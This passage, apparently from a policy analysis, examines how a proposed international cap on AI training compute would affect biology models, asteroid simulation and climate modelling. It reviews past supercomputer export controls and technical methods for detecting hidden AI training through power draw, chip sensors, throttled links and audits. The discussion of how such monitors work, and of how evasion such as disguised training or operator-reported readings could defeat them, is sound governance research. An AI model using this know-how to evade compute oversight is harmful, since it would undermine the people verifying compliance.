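6 × 40.3 × 10^9 parameters × 9.3 × 10^12 letters ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

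Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that the developers used about 2,000 H100s to train Evo 2. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would have taken about six weeks. Sixteen H100s running at the same speed would take fifteen years.

The repealed American order of 2023 required reports on biological sequence models trained with 10^23 operations or more, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. That threshold is much lower than MIRI's. The table compares both thresholds with the computing used to train five models. The estimate for EDEN, a genome model from the company Basecamp Research, comes from *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Brixi and colleagues.

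| Model | Type | Training FLOP | Multiple of MIRI's cap (10^24) | Multiple of the 2023 reporting threshold (10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Genome | 2.25 × 10^24 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| EDEN | Genome | 1.95 × 10^24 | 1.95 | 19.5 |
| ESM3 | Protein | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.07 | 10.7 |
| xTrimo | Protein | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Evo 1 | Genome | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

ESM3 exceeds the cap by so little that its developers could probably have stayed under it by training slightly less, with little loss of quality. The two largest genome models would have needed either an exemption or a cut of roughly half in their training compute. EDEN is a year newer than Evo 2 but took slightly less compute, so the largest biological models are not growing as fast as chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds that the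 largest biological training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those of the leading general-purpose systems.

Epoch AI also thinks that a lack of good data holds these models back more than a lack of compute. If so, the cap would do less damage than the table suggests. About a fifth of the models in the database were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. MIRI's draft would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is about 4 per cent of what Evo 2 took and plenty for most laboratories. But more data may make more compute worthwhile. Munsamy and colleagues trained models of three sizes on two collections of DNA, and extra compute reduced errors faster on the more varied collection.

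The benefits are real but early. Munsamy and colleagues used EDEN to design 33 small proteins meant to kill bacteria, and 32 of them worked in laboratory tests, some against strains that resist many antibiotics. They caution that the proteins still need work on stability and toxicity before they could be used as medicines. The paper is a preprint by the model's developers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews other results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants of the virus would spread or escape immunity. More recently, a team used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. Doctors already use bacteria-infecting viruses as an experimental treatment for infections that antibiotics can't cure.

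### Why this exemption is hard to judge

An exemption for these models would be easy to justify if superintelligence were the only concern, because a network trained only on DNA can't write software or plan a takeover. MIRI's draft already encourages AI research on drug discovery, and its carve-out clause could authorise the larger runs. But the exemption could itself affect the risk of a pandemic. A prediction of how a virus might escape immunity helps vaccine makers prepare, but it could also interest somebody who wants a more dangerous virus. A carve-out would take the opposite approach to the 2023 order, which called for closer scrutiny of models trained on biological data.

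The evidence of misuse is limited and comes mostly from tests of chatbots. Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. They describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks relevant to virology, although the novices made modest progress on some intermediate steps. The effect was much larger in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, where novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers think laboratory trials understate the danger, and newer models are more capable than those in the randomised trial.

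Most leading chatbots took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap would prevent more capable successors even if biological models were exempt, which might reduce the help available to novices. An exemption would matter more to trained biologists, who can interpret a genome model's output and have the equipment to act on it. Nearly all of them want to cure diseases, but the few who don't would start with skills that novices lack.

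Developers have tried to make the models safer by leaving out dangerous data. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training. When they tested the model on proteins from human viruses, its output was effectively random. They warned that further training might undo the effect of the exclusion, and Chan and colleagues report that other researchers have since used it to restore a modest ability to recognise variants that escape immunity. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of the models in its database.

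An inspector who approves a model can't recall it once its parameters are public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. An exemption could let a group train a large model on condition that outsiders test it before release, or that only vetted users can download it. These conditions would reduce the danger but also make the model less useful to small laboratories, which benefit most from free tools.

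Compute may be the wrong way to decide which biological models need oversight. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes oversight only for models that use very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, or that use less but are trained on especially sensitive data. No model in the table comes close to that much compute, so in practice oversight would depend on the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends controlling access to a narrow set of such data and leaving the vast majority open. This seems better targeted than a compute cap, because a small model trained on sensitive data could be more dangerous than Evo 2. However, vaccine researchers need some of the same data, so governments would have to vet them quickly.

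The case for leniency also depends on whether better tools help defenders more than attackers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* calls biological risks "offense-dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage. A defender has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Moderna designed its vaccine in days, but regulators authorised it eleven months later, so faster design alone would have saved little time. But defenders are far more numerous and better funded, and an attacker still has to turn a design into a physical organism. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, although Chan and colleagues warn that screening has to keep up with AI-designed sequences. A conditional exemption, with limits on data and tests before release, seems more sensible than a blanket exemption or a ban.

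### Asteroids and the DART mission

An asteroid's path depends mainly on the gravity of the Sun, the planets and a few large asteroids, so predicting it takes little arithmetic. To estimate the chance of an impact, astronomers can calculate thousands of slightly different orbits that all fit the observations and count how many hit the Earth. Suppose they follow 10,000 orbits for a century in one-day steps, with a generous 10,000 operations per step:

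10,000 orbits × 36,500 steps × 10,000 operations ≈ 3.7 × 10^12 operations

A laptop that performed 10 billion operations per second would finish the calculation in about six minutes. Telescope time is much scarcer than computing power. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent. New observations reduced the estimate to almost nothing within a week.

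Deflecting an asteroid is harder to simulate. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened its orbit by 33 minutes, from a little under twelve hours. Debris flying backwards from the crater pushed the asteroid further than the spacecraft alone would have done. Scientists describe this extra push with a factor called beta, which would be 1 if there were no debris. For DART it was about 3.6, if Dimorphos is as dense as they assume:

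change in speed ≈ beta × spacecraft mass × impact speed ÷ asteroid mass

3.6 × 580 kg × 6,100 m/s ÷ (4.3 × 10^9 kg) ≈ 0.003 m/s

That is 3 millimetres per second, which could be enough to turn a hit into a miss if the push came decades in advance. Before the mission, simulations gave a wide range of values for beta because it depended on how strong and porous the asteroid was, which a faster computer could not have determined. The European Space Agency launched its Hera spacecraft in 2024 to measure Dimorphos's mass and examine the damage.

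Simulations of the crash, and of the blast or tsunami that an asteroid would cause on Earth, do use supercomputers, though not on the scale of AI. NASA has simulated asteroids exploding in the atmosphere on its Pleiades machine. According to the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, Pleiades had 7.09 petaflops. That is less than twice what MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Researchers can estimate how dust and soot from a very large impact would cool the planet with the same kind of coarse climate model they use for nuclear winter.

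A nuclear explosion may be the only way to deflect a very large asteroid, or one that astronomers discover late. Seth Baum has analysed the risks of this option. Much of the expertise for simulating such an explosion is at the weapons laboratories, so this part of planetary defence would depend on the conditions under which inspectors let those laboratories keep running their computers.

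## Past export controls on supercomputers and what they did

Weather services and weapons laboratories have wanted the same computers for decades, so governments have had to decide who could buy them. From the 1940s, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries, and they later extended the restrictions to other countries that might build nuclear weapons. The controls kept most of the fastest machines out of those countries during the Cold War, but there is little public evidence that they stopped or delayed any particular weapon.

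### Thresholds, promises and inspections

In 1949 the Western allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. By the early 1980s Japanese companies had begun to compete with American ones in making the fastest computers, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed on joint rules for exporting them. The rules at first covered about ten named machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a study for the American government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). From 1991 they applied to any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS is roughly a million 64-bit FLOP/s.

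A company had to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell a faster computer and explain how the buyer would use the machine. Licences for riskier destinations came with conditions. According to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a 1999 report by a US House select committee, there could be up to 36, including daily checks of the computer's logs and quarterly visits from an independent auditor. Goodman and colleagues also mention 24-hour surveillance and limits on which staff could use the machine.

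Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government kept raising the export threshold. The 1999 figures come from Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

| Year | Computers under strict control |
|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named machines, and new ones above 100 million FLOP/s |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS and above |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS and above |
| 1996 | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India; above 2,000 for military buyers |
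| 1999 (announced) | Above 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Russia; above 6,500 for military buyers |

The limit for civilian buyers in Russia rose 63-fold in eight years, doubling about every sixteen months. The limits still look tiny today. A single H100 performs 64-bit arithmetic almost 5,000 times as fast as the 7,000 MTOPS computer that required extensive paperwork in 1996.

Goodman and colleagues argue that a sensible threshold has to lie above the speed of computers that are too small, cheap and common to control, and below the speed at which important military uses begin. They put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, including weather forecasts detailed enough for military operations. Once ordinary computers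 could do a military job, controlling faster ones no longer prevented it.

Goodman and colleagues think the Cold War controls worked "beyond reasonable expectations", because they know of few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, says the controls worked because the machines were large, manufacturers built only a few, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help to keep them running. But the controls did not stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 warheads.

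### A Cray for the monsoon

India's farmers depend on the summer monsoon, which can bring drought one year and floods the next. In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast it. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1986, reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150. At the slower speed, more than six of the ten days would pass before the forecast was ready.

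American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would use the computer to design nuclear weapons. The Americans at first wanted to operate the computer themselves and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and the American negotiators reportedly dropped both demands.

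The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but the United States would sell only the single-processor X-MP/14, for $20 million. A minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the smaller model met India's needs and used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). He was defending the purchase, so he had reason to play down the difference.

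The difference probably was modest, however. By the cube rule, a forecast that takes the same time would need grid squares roughly this much wider:

one processor instead of two: 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as wide

no supercomputer at all: (150 ÷ 5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.1 times as wide

Refusing the second processor therefore hurt India's forecasters much less than refusing the sale would have. They also lost time, because negotiations had already been deadlocked for about a year by the end of 1986.

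The safeguards seem to have worked at the weather centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* reports that the Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994. Stuart Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that engineers developing combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had asked to use the machine for urgent calculations and had to leave without doing them. This is the best evidence in these cases that a government can let a weather service have a powerful computer without helping weapons designers. But it comes from one press report, which the manufacturer's officials cited in their defence, and it concerns engineers who asked openly, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped covert use.

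A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the American government spent two years arguing about safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer for a machine with 11-year-old technology, so the company used the computer to test spare parts.

Meanwhile, India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked up to 256 small processors. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though still far behind Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Britain, Canada and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. The comparison with Cray probably overstates PARAM's performance, because programmers find it hard to keep hundreds of small processors busy at once. The dispute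 gave India a computer industry that depended on imported processors.

Critics and supporters of the controls both claimed events had proved them right. Cray's head of international trade said the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, said having to build its own computer made things harder for India, as the policy intended. Johnston reports that supporters also made a stronger claim, that the delay postponed India's secret nuclear work, but he names no weapon that India finished late as a result.

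After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Milhollin's Wisconsin Project argued in *Made in America?* that India and Pakistan were building nuclear missiles with American technology, and mentioned DEC and IBM computers already in use there. If those computers were good enough for the work, the refusal to supply a Cray cannot have been a serious obstacle.

India's weather forecasters eventually went back to American machines. Cray later announced a $67 million contract with India's Ministry of Earth Sciences for two weather and climate supercomputers, which it said were together the largest computing resource in the country. PARAM had given India an alternative to Cray, but its forecasters preferred Cray once they could buy freely.

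### Russian laboratories that said they were studying pollution

In late 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. The stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. According to *Export Controls* (Johnson, 1997), testimony for Congress's audit office, the American government asked for more information, then returned the applications without a decision, which blocked the sales.

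The laboratories then bought other American computers without licences. Silicon Graphics sold four to Chelyabinsk-70 in late 1996 for $650,000. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the buyer had promised to use them to model water pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16 for $2.1 million, according to Arms Control Today (1998). Citing court papers, Miller (1998) reports that the subsidiary told its head office the computers were for oil-field research, but that one of its employees installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory.

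A rule change had made this easier by letting exporters decide for themselves, from January 1996, whether a sale needed a licence. The Silicon Graphics machines, which ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, were legal to sell to a civilian buyer in Russia but not to a military one. The company said it had not realised who the buyer was. Johnston points out that the laboratory stated on its own website that it designed nuclear explosives.

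The American government found out about the purchases when Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced them in early 1997. He said Russia needed the computers to keep its warheads reliable without testing them. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.67 million, about four times the price of the computers. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay about $1.2 million, according to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Russia at first declined to return the IBM machines, but in 1999 it agreed to move 16 of them to a civilian centre.

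The purchases greatly increased the laboratories' computing power. Harold Johnson, of Congress's audit office, estimates that the laboratories' fastest computer had probably been no faster than about 3,500 MTOPS, and that the new machines at Chelyabinsk-70 would reach about 9,000 if linked together, and possibly 14,000 with other purchases. This was still far too little for a full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion, for which the House committee's report gives a minimum of 1 million MTOPS, about 70 times the 14,000 figure. Nobody has shown publicly that the purchases improved a Russian warhead, or that the earlier controls had prevented an improvement.

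The dispute also put American export policy in conflict with the nuclear test ban. The United States wanted Russia to maintain its warheads without testing, as American laboratories did. Russian officials claimed that American negotiators had promised them computers in exchange for signing the ban, which the Americans denied. The United States was willing to help Russia keep its weapons safe, but not to improve their performance. That line is hard to draw, since Los Alamos treats a weapon's performance as essentially the same as its reliability.

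For environmental scientists, the worst effect was probably suspicion. Weapons laboratories do study pollution, and some of the stated purposes may have been partly true, but after 1997 an official who read "modelling of the atmosphere" on a Russian application had good reason to doubt it. Decades of restrictions also did not give Russia a competitive chip industry. In 1991, a joint American and Russian study that Johnston cites found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the Intel 386 processor, which was already common in American desktop computers.

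### China before 2015

American companies sold far more computers to China than to Russia. The House committee estimates that China may have received 603 American machines above 2,000 MTOPS between 1996 and late 1998, most of them without individual licences. American officials had made only one check in China on how a buyer was using such a computer. A 1998 agreement allowed more visits, but inspectors could confirm only where a computer was, not how it was being used.

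The committee judged that China had used high-performance computers in its nuclear weapons work. It also acknowledged that a country can design a warhead without them and that little was known about how China used them. The sales figures are therefore better evidence than the claims about weapons.

At the time China had almost no supercomputer industry of its own, although it had assembled several machines from American chips. Comparing China with India suggests that refusing to sell computers to a country makes it more likely to build its own. But two countries are not much evidence, and China later became a leading builder after years of fairly open trade.

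By 1998 the official case for controls had become more cautious. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the 1995 study, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It reported difficulty finding any military use that was vital, feasible for a rival, and impossible without a computer that governments could still control.

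### From Tianhe-2 to AI chips

In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese institutions connected with Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. It said the institutions were believed to be involved in nuclear explosive activities. The restriction stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2.

China's supercomputers continued to improve after the 2015 restriction. By about 2018, Tianhe-2's builders had replaced its Intel accelerators with Chinese ones, making it nearly twice as fast. In 2016 another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, became the world's fastest. It ran an atmospheric simulation that won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, so climate science was among the first fields to benefit. China had been developing the Sunway processors for years before the restriction, so the restriction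 cannot have caused all of this progress, but it probably strengthened the case for spending more on Chinese processors.

The United States added the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon and several related organisations to its restricted list in 2019, and seven more chip designers and computing centres in 2021. These listings directly affected scientists, because national supercomputing centres serve universities as well as the military. Chinese centres also largely stopped submitting new machines to the public ranking of supercomputers, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the effects of the controls.

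In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a broader rule restricting exports of chips for any supercomputer in China that can perform 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. The rule defines a supercomputer by its speed and size, regardless of purpose. A climate-modelling machine with the 20,480 chips that ran ICON would have about seven times the 64-bit limit.

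The rule is hard to enforce because an exporter has to predict how a buyer will arrange its chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, examined this problem in 2025, when Chinese technology companies had ordered about 1.3 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips. To stay under the limit, the companies would have needed to divide the chips among nearly 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which the institute thought very unlikely. Soon afterwards, the American government told NVIDIA that the exports fell under the supercomputer restrictions.

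The US government reversed that decision later in 2025 and agreed to license the H20. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying American chips. Repeated changes like these make it hard to measure the effect of any one rule.

The controls have both encouraged and obstructed Chinese chip-making. Huawei's 910C was expected to reach about 60 per cent of the H100's speed at inference. But IFP reports that Huawei relied on more than two million chip dies bought from Taiwan's TSMC through shell companies, in violation of American rules, and on memory it stockpiled after planned restrictions leaked. IFP estimated that Huawei might have enough parts for about a million chips. Even if each were only half as fast as an H100, together they would have more than 30,000 times the computing power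 of MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

Chinese climate science has remained strong. The global model that ran on a 1.5 km grid in 2026 reportedly used a cluster made by Sugon, seven years after the United States had restricted the company. Less prominent groups may have suffered, since prize-winning work would not show the years a centre spent waiting for chips or the months it spent rewriting its code. China's LineShine also uses roughly 15 per cent more electricity per 64-bit operation than America's El Capitan, though design choices may explain as much of this difference as export controls do.

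There is no sign that the controls stopped China's nuclear build-up. Outside estimates put its arsenal at about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in early 2025. The number of warheads depends more on political decisions and the supply of nuclear material than on computing, so the controls could still have made new types harder to design. Only people with access to classified information could confirm that.

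### Denying rivals compared with limiting everyone

In all these cases, some countries withheld computers from others while continuing to build their own. When the United States refuses to sell a chip to China, somebody else can usually buy it. IFP gives this as an argument for controls, because it expects cancelled Chinese orders to free manufacturing capacity for American buyers. The world's total computing power hardly changes, and scientists in favoured countries may even benefit. A worldwide limit on chip production would leave scientists in every country with less computing power, so it could affect science much more than export controls have.

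A shared limit could also be harder to evade. India could buy processors for PARAM on the open market, but it would have had far fewer options if every manufacturer's government had blocked the sales. Dishonest buyers would still be a problem, since the Russian laboratories and Huawei both obtained American or Taiwanese technology while the rules were in force.

India's objection to inspectors might have been weaker if Indian inspectors had been allowed into American laboratories in return. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would inspect each other. We can't tell from the supercomputer controls whether reciprocity would be enough to persuade a government to open its weapons laboratories.

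Pressure from industry would change too. In the 1990s American companies argued that strict thresholds lost them sales to foreign competitors, and Johnston cites an industry estimate that the controls cost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. A limit that applied to every country would remove that complaint, but chip companies everywhere would lose business. The training threshold in MIRI's draft would also need to fall as algorithms improved, whereas the governments that controlled supercomputers in the 1990s eased industry's objections by raising their thresholds.

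## Technical studies of whether permitted computing can be told apart from AI training

American inspectors in China in the late 1990s could confirm where a computer was, but not what it was calculating. An exemption for scientific simulation would work only if inspectors could tell a simulation from an AI training run, preferably without reading secret code. Researchers can now tell them apart fairly well on one chip in a laboratory, but their main tests have used short non-AI calculations rather than climate or weapons simulations running on a supercomputer.

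### How training differs from simulation

Training repeats a short cycle. The network processes a batch of examples, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to its errors, and updates the parameters. In a large run, the chips also have to share their corrections, and they use less power while they wait. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this rise and fall in power use, which typically repeats about once a second.

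A climate model repeats a cycle too, but ICON's is faster. On the 1.25 km grid, each time step covers ten seconds of weather, so at full speed the model takes:

145.7 simulated days × 8,640 steps per day ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 15 steps per second

However, many climate models save time by running some calculations, such as those for sunlight and heat radiation, only every few steps. If ICON did so every twelfth step, the cycle would repeat 1.2 times a second, which is within the range that Kimpson and colleagues search for signs of training. They warn that non-AI programs with a similar rhythm would set off their detector, but they did not test a climate model.

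Memory use and network traffic can also help distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Training spends much of its time multiplying large matrices, whereas the climate model ICON spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Chips training a neural network also have to combine corrections from the whole group, not just from neighbouring chips.

Numerical precision is a weaker clue to whether a computer is training AI than it seems, because some physical models, including ECMWF's, run largely on 32 bits instead of 64. Limiting chips to 64-bit arithmetic would force such a model to move twice as much data, which could nearly halve its speed. The same limit would slow AI training on an H100 by a factor of about 15 to 30. A machine with ICON's 20,480 chips would then take one or two months, instead of two days, to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations. This would give inspectors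 more time, but inspections would still be necessary.

### Tests on chips and in simulated data centres

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Simulations use some of the same non-AI calculations, but a complete climate model combines many of them, so the classifier could be more or less accurate on one.

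Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that differed from those recordings. This method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the samples that contained training, including disguised training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. At the same rate, a machine with 20,480 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips at once.

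Kimpson's method could be inconvenient for scientists who often change their programs. Its alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran non-AI calculations that nobody had declared. The method is meant to flag undeclared work, so a climate group would have to record a new reference for each substantially different program. A reference from one session also wrongly flagged 29 per cent of samples of the same work on other days, so the group would need to record several sessions. A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's raised no alarms when Kimpson tried it on the undeclared non-AI work, so it might suit a research centre better.

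Chips also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second without slowing the chip. Kimpson puts the method's accuracy at 98 per cent across nine types of GPU. A detailed profiling tool makes the same work take 13 to 54 times as long. The weakness of the built-in sensors is that the operator's own software reports the readings.

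A meter on a whole site would be simpler to install and harder for the operator to interfere with. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they also ask how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out. According to Kimpson, inspectors could determine this much more precisely if they could re-run the declared work.

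### How soon the checks could be ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They think the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work. A determined government could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it offers little help with university clusters just above MIRI's 16-chip limit.

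Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They add that devices outside the chips might take only several months to design and install. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic; for instance, they assume that a treaty would have to cover secret military uses of AI.

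Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so they support each other less than two independent reports would. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, also contributed to the Harack report.

| Method | Evidence so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each chip | Measured on one H200 (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Thousands of probes, and false alarms |
| Sensors inside chips | Measured on nine types of GPU (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) | The operator's software reports the readings |
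| Power meter for a whole site | Simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | Other work can have a similar rhythm |
| Devices that record network traffic | Proposed, perhaps ready in months (Harack and colleagues) | Unknown cost on a large scale |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Proposed for treaties (Baker and colleagues) | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Common in other fields (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on what staff know and will reveal |

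An exemption needs evidence both that a cluster ran only its declared work and that this work is allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses only the first, aiming to prove from the cluster's data traffic that nobody ran undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list only a few options for non-AI work. The user could move the work to ordinary processors or replace a simulation with a neural network. Inspectors could classify the program from its code or data traffic, develop a special protocol for it, or read everything if nothing is secret.

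### Why slower links would hurt a climate model

Inspectors could make training impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips, instead of watching the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed groups of chips, called pods, with fast connections inside and very slow ones outside. A pod can answer questions over a slow connection because it needs to exchange only text with the rest of the world, whereas pods training a model together have to exchange corrections for billions of parameters.

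Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through an example with pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Training it in the usual way needs about 131 gigabytes per second in and out of each pod, while inference needs about 85 kilobytes per second. They assume that better methods could cut training's requirement to 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would make even training with those methods about a hundred times slower.

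ICON's 20,480 chips would fill 160 such pods. Its 1.25 km grid has about 326 million columns of cells, so each pod would simulate a patch roughly 1,430 columns square. Suppose that the model has 90 layers and that each cell on the edge of a patch sends five 64-bit numbers to the next pod at every step:

4 × 1,430 columns × 90 layers × 5 numbers × 8 bytes ≈ 21 million bytes per step

21 million bytes ÷ 125,000 bytes per second ≈ 165 seconds per step

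At full speed a step takes about 0.07 seconds, so the model would run about 2,400 times slower, and a one-day forecast would take more than two weeks. The real delay would probably be longer, because models usually exchange data several times per step.

A limit loose enough for ICON to run at full speed would also allow the training methods that Scher and Thiergart want to prevent. By this estimate, ICON needs about 300 megabytes per second for each pod, over twenty times as much as those methods need.

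Coarser models would be much less affected, because they could run inside one pod. Judging by ICON's memory needs, 128 chips could probably hold a global model with a grid of about 5 km. But one snapshot of its results might be half a terabyte, which would take 46 days to transfer out of the pod. Scher and Thiergart propose opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours, because loading Llama would otherwise take 75 days.

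They think such limits could be ready in less than two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that the benefits would be temporary, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The limits would still hinder large simulations after those benefits faded.

Devices that inspect network traffic could also slow simulations if they delayed each message. Shen, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *LLAMP*, found that a delay of 20 microseconds could slow MILC, a particle physics code, while the climate model ICON tolerated more than 650 microseconds. LULESH, which simulates a blast wave, was in between. Inspectors should therefore test their devices with each centre's own programs.

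### A physical climate model on an open machine

A public climate model is the easiest case because inspectors can read its code and output. They could compile the program, watch it start, and later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run from its saved states. If the results matched, they would know that the declared simulation had taken place. The stretches would have to be short, since rounding differences between computers grow quickly in simulated weather.

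The difficulty is how little time a prohibited run needs. The two days that a machine of ICON's size would take to reach MIRI's ceiling are only about 2.5 per cent of a 75-day simulation. If the operator's records were false for that share of the time, the chance that at least one of n random samples would reveal it is:

1 − 0.975^n

For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would need about 120 samples. If each sample covered one simulated hour, re-running them all would take less than four hours on 2,048 chips, plus the time to load the saved states. That is about 0.02 per cent of the computing in the original run. But the inspectors would need a trusted computer with 2,048 chips, the smallest number on which the model fits. They could use part of the centre's own machine if they controlled that part during the test.

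Inspectors would also have to account for time lost to breakdowns and maintenance, which could easily exceed two days in 75. A power meter could help, since a broken machine uses little electricity. Counting operations would work badly, because an inspector who assumed efficient use would suspect an honest climate group of hiding computation. Baker and colleagues note that chips can use anything from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, and a memory-limited model like ICON leaves much of it unused. Counting hours and comparing them with the speed of the re-run samples would be fairer.

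The scientists would mainly face paperwork and have less freedom to try new programs without notice. Kimpson compares an alarm with an "anomaly" in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. A climate centre would benefit from the same rule if it could keep running during the investigation.

### A learned weather model

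Training a machine-learning weather model is AI training, so even a perfect detector would flag it. Inspectors would have to check the model's size and purpose. They could calculate the number of operations from the network's design and the number of training examples, then confirm that the developers used the data they declared. ERA5, the usual training data, is public, so most developers would have few secrets to protect.

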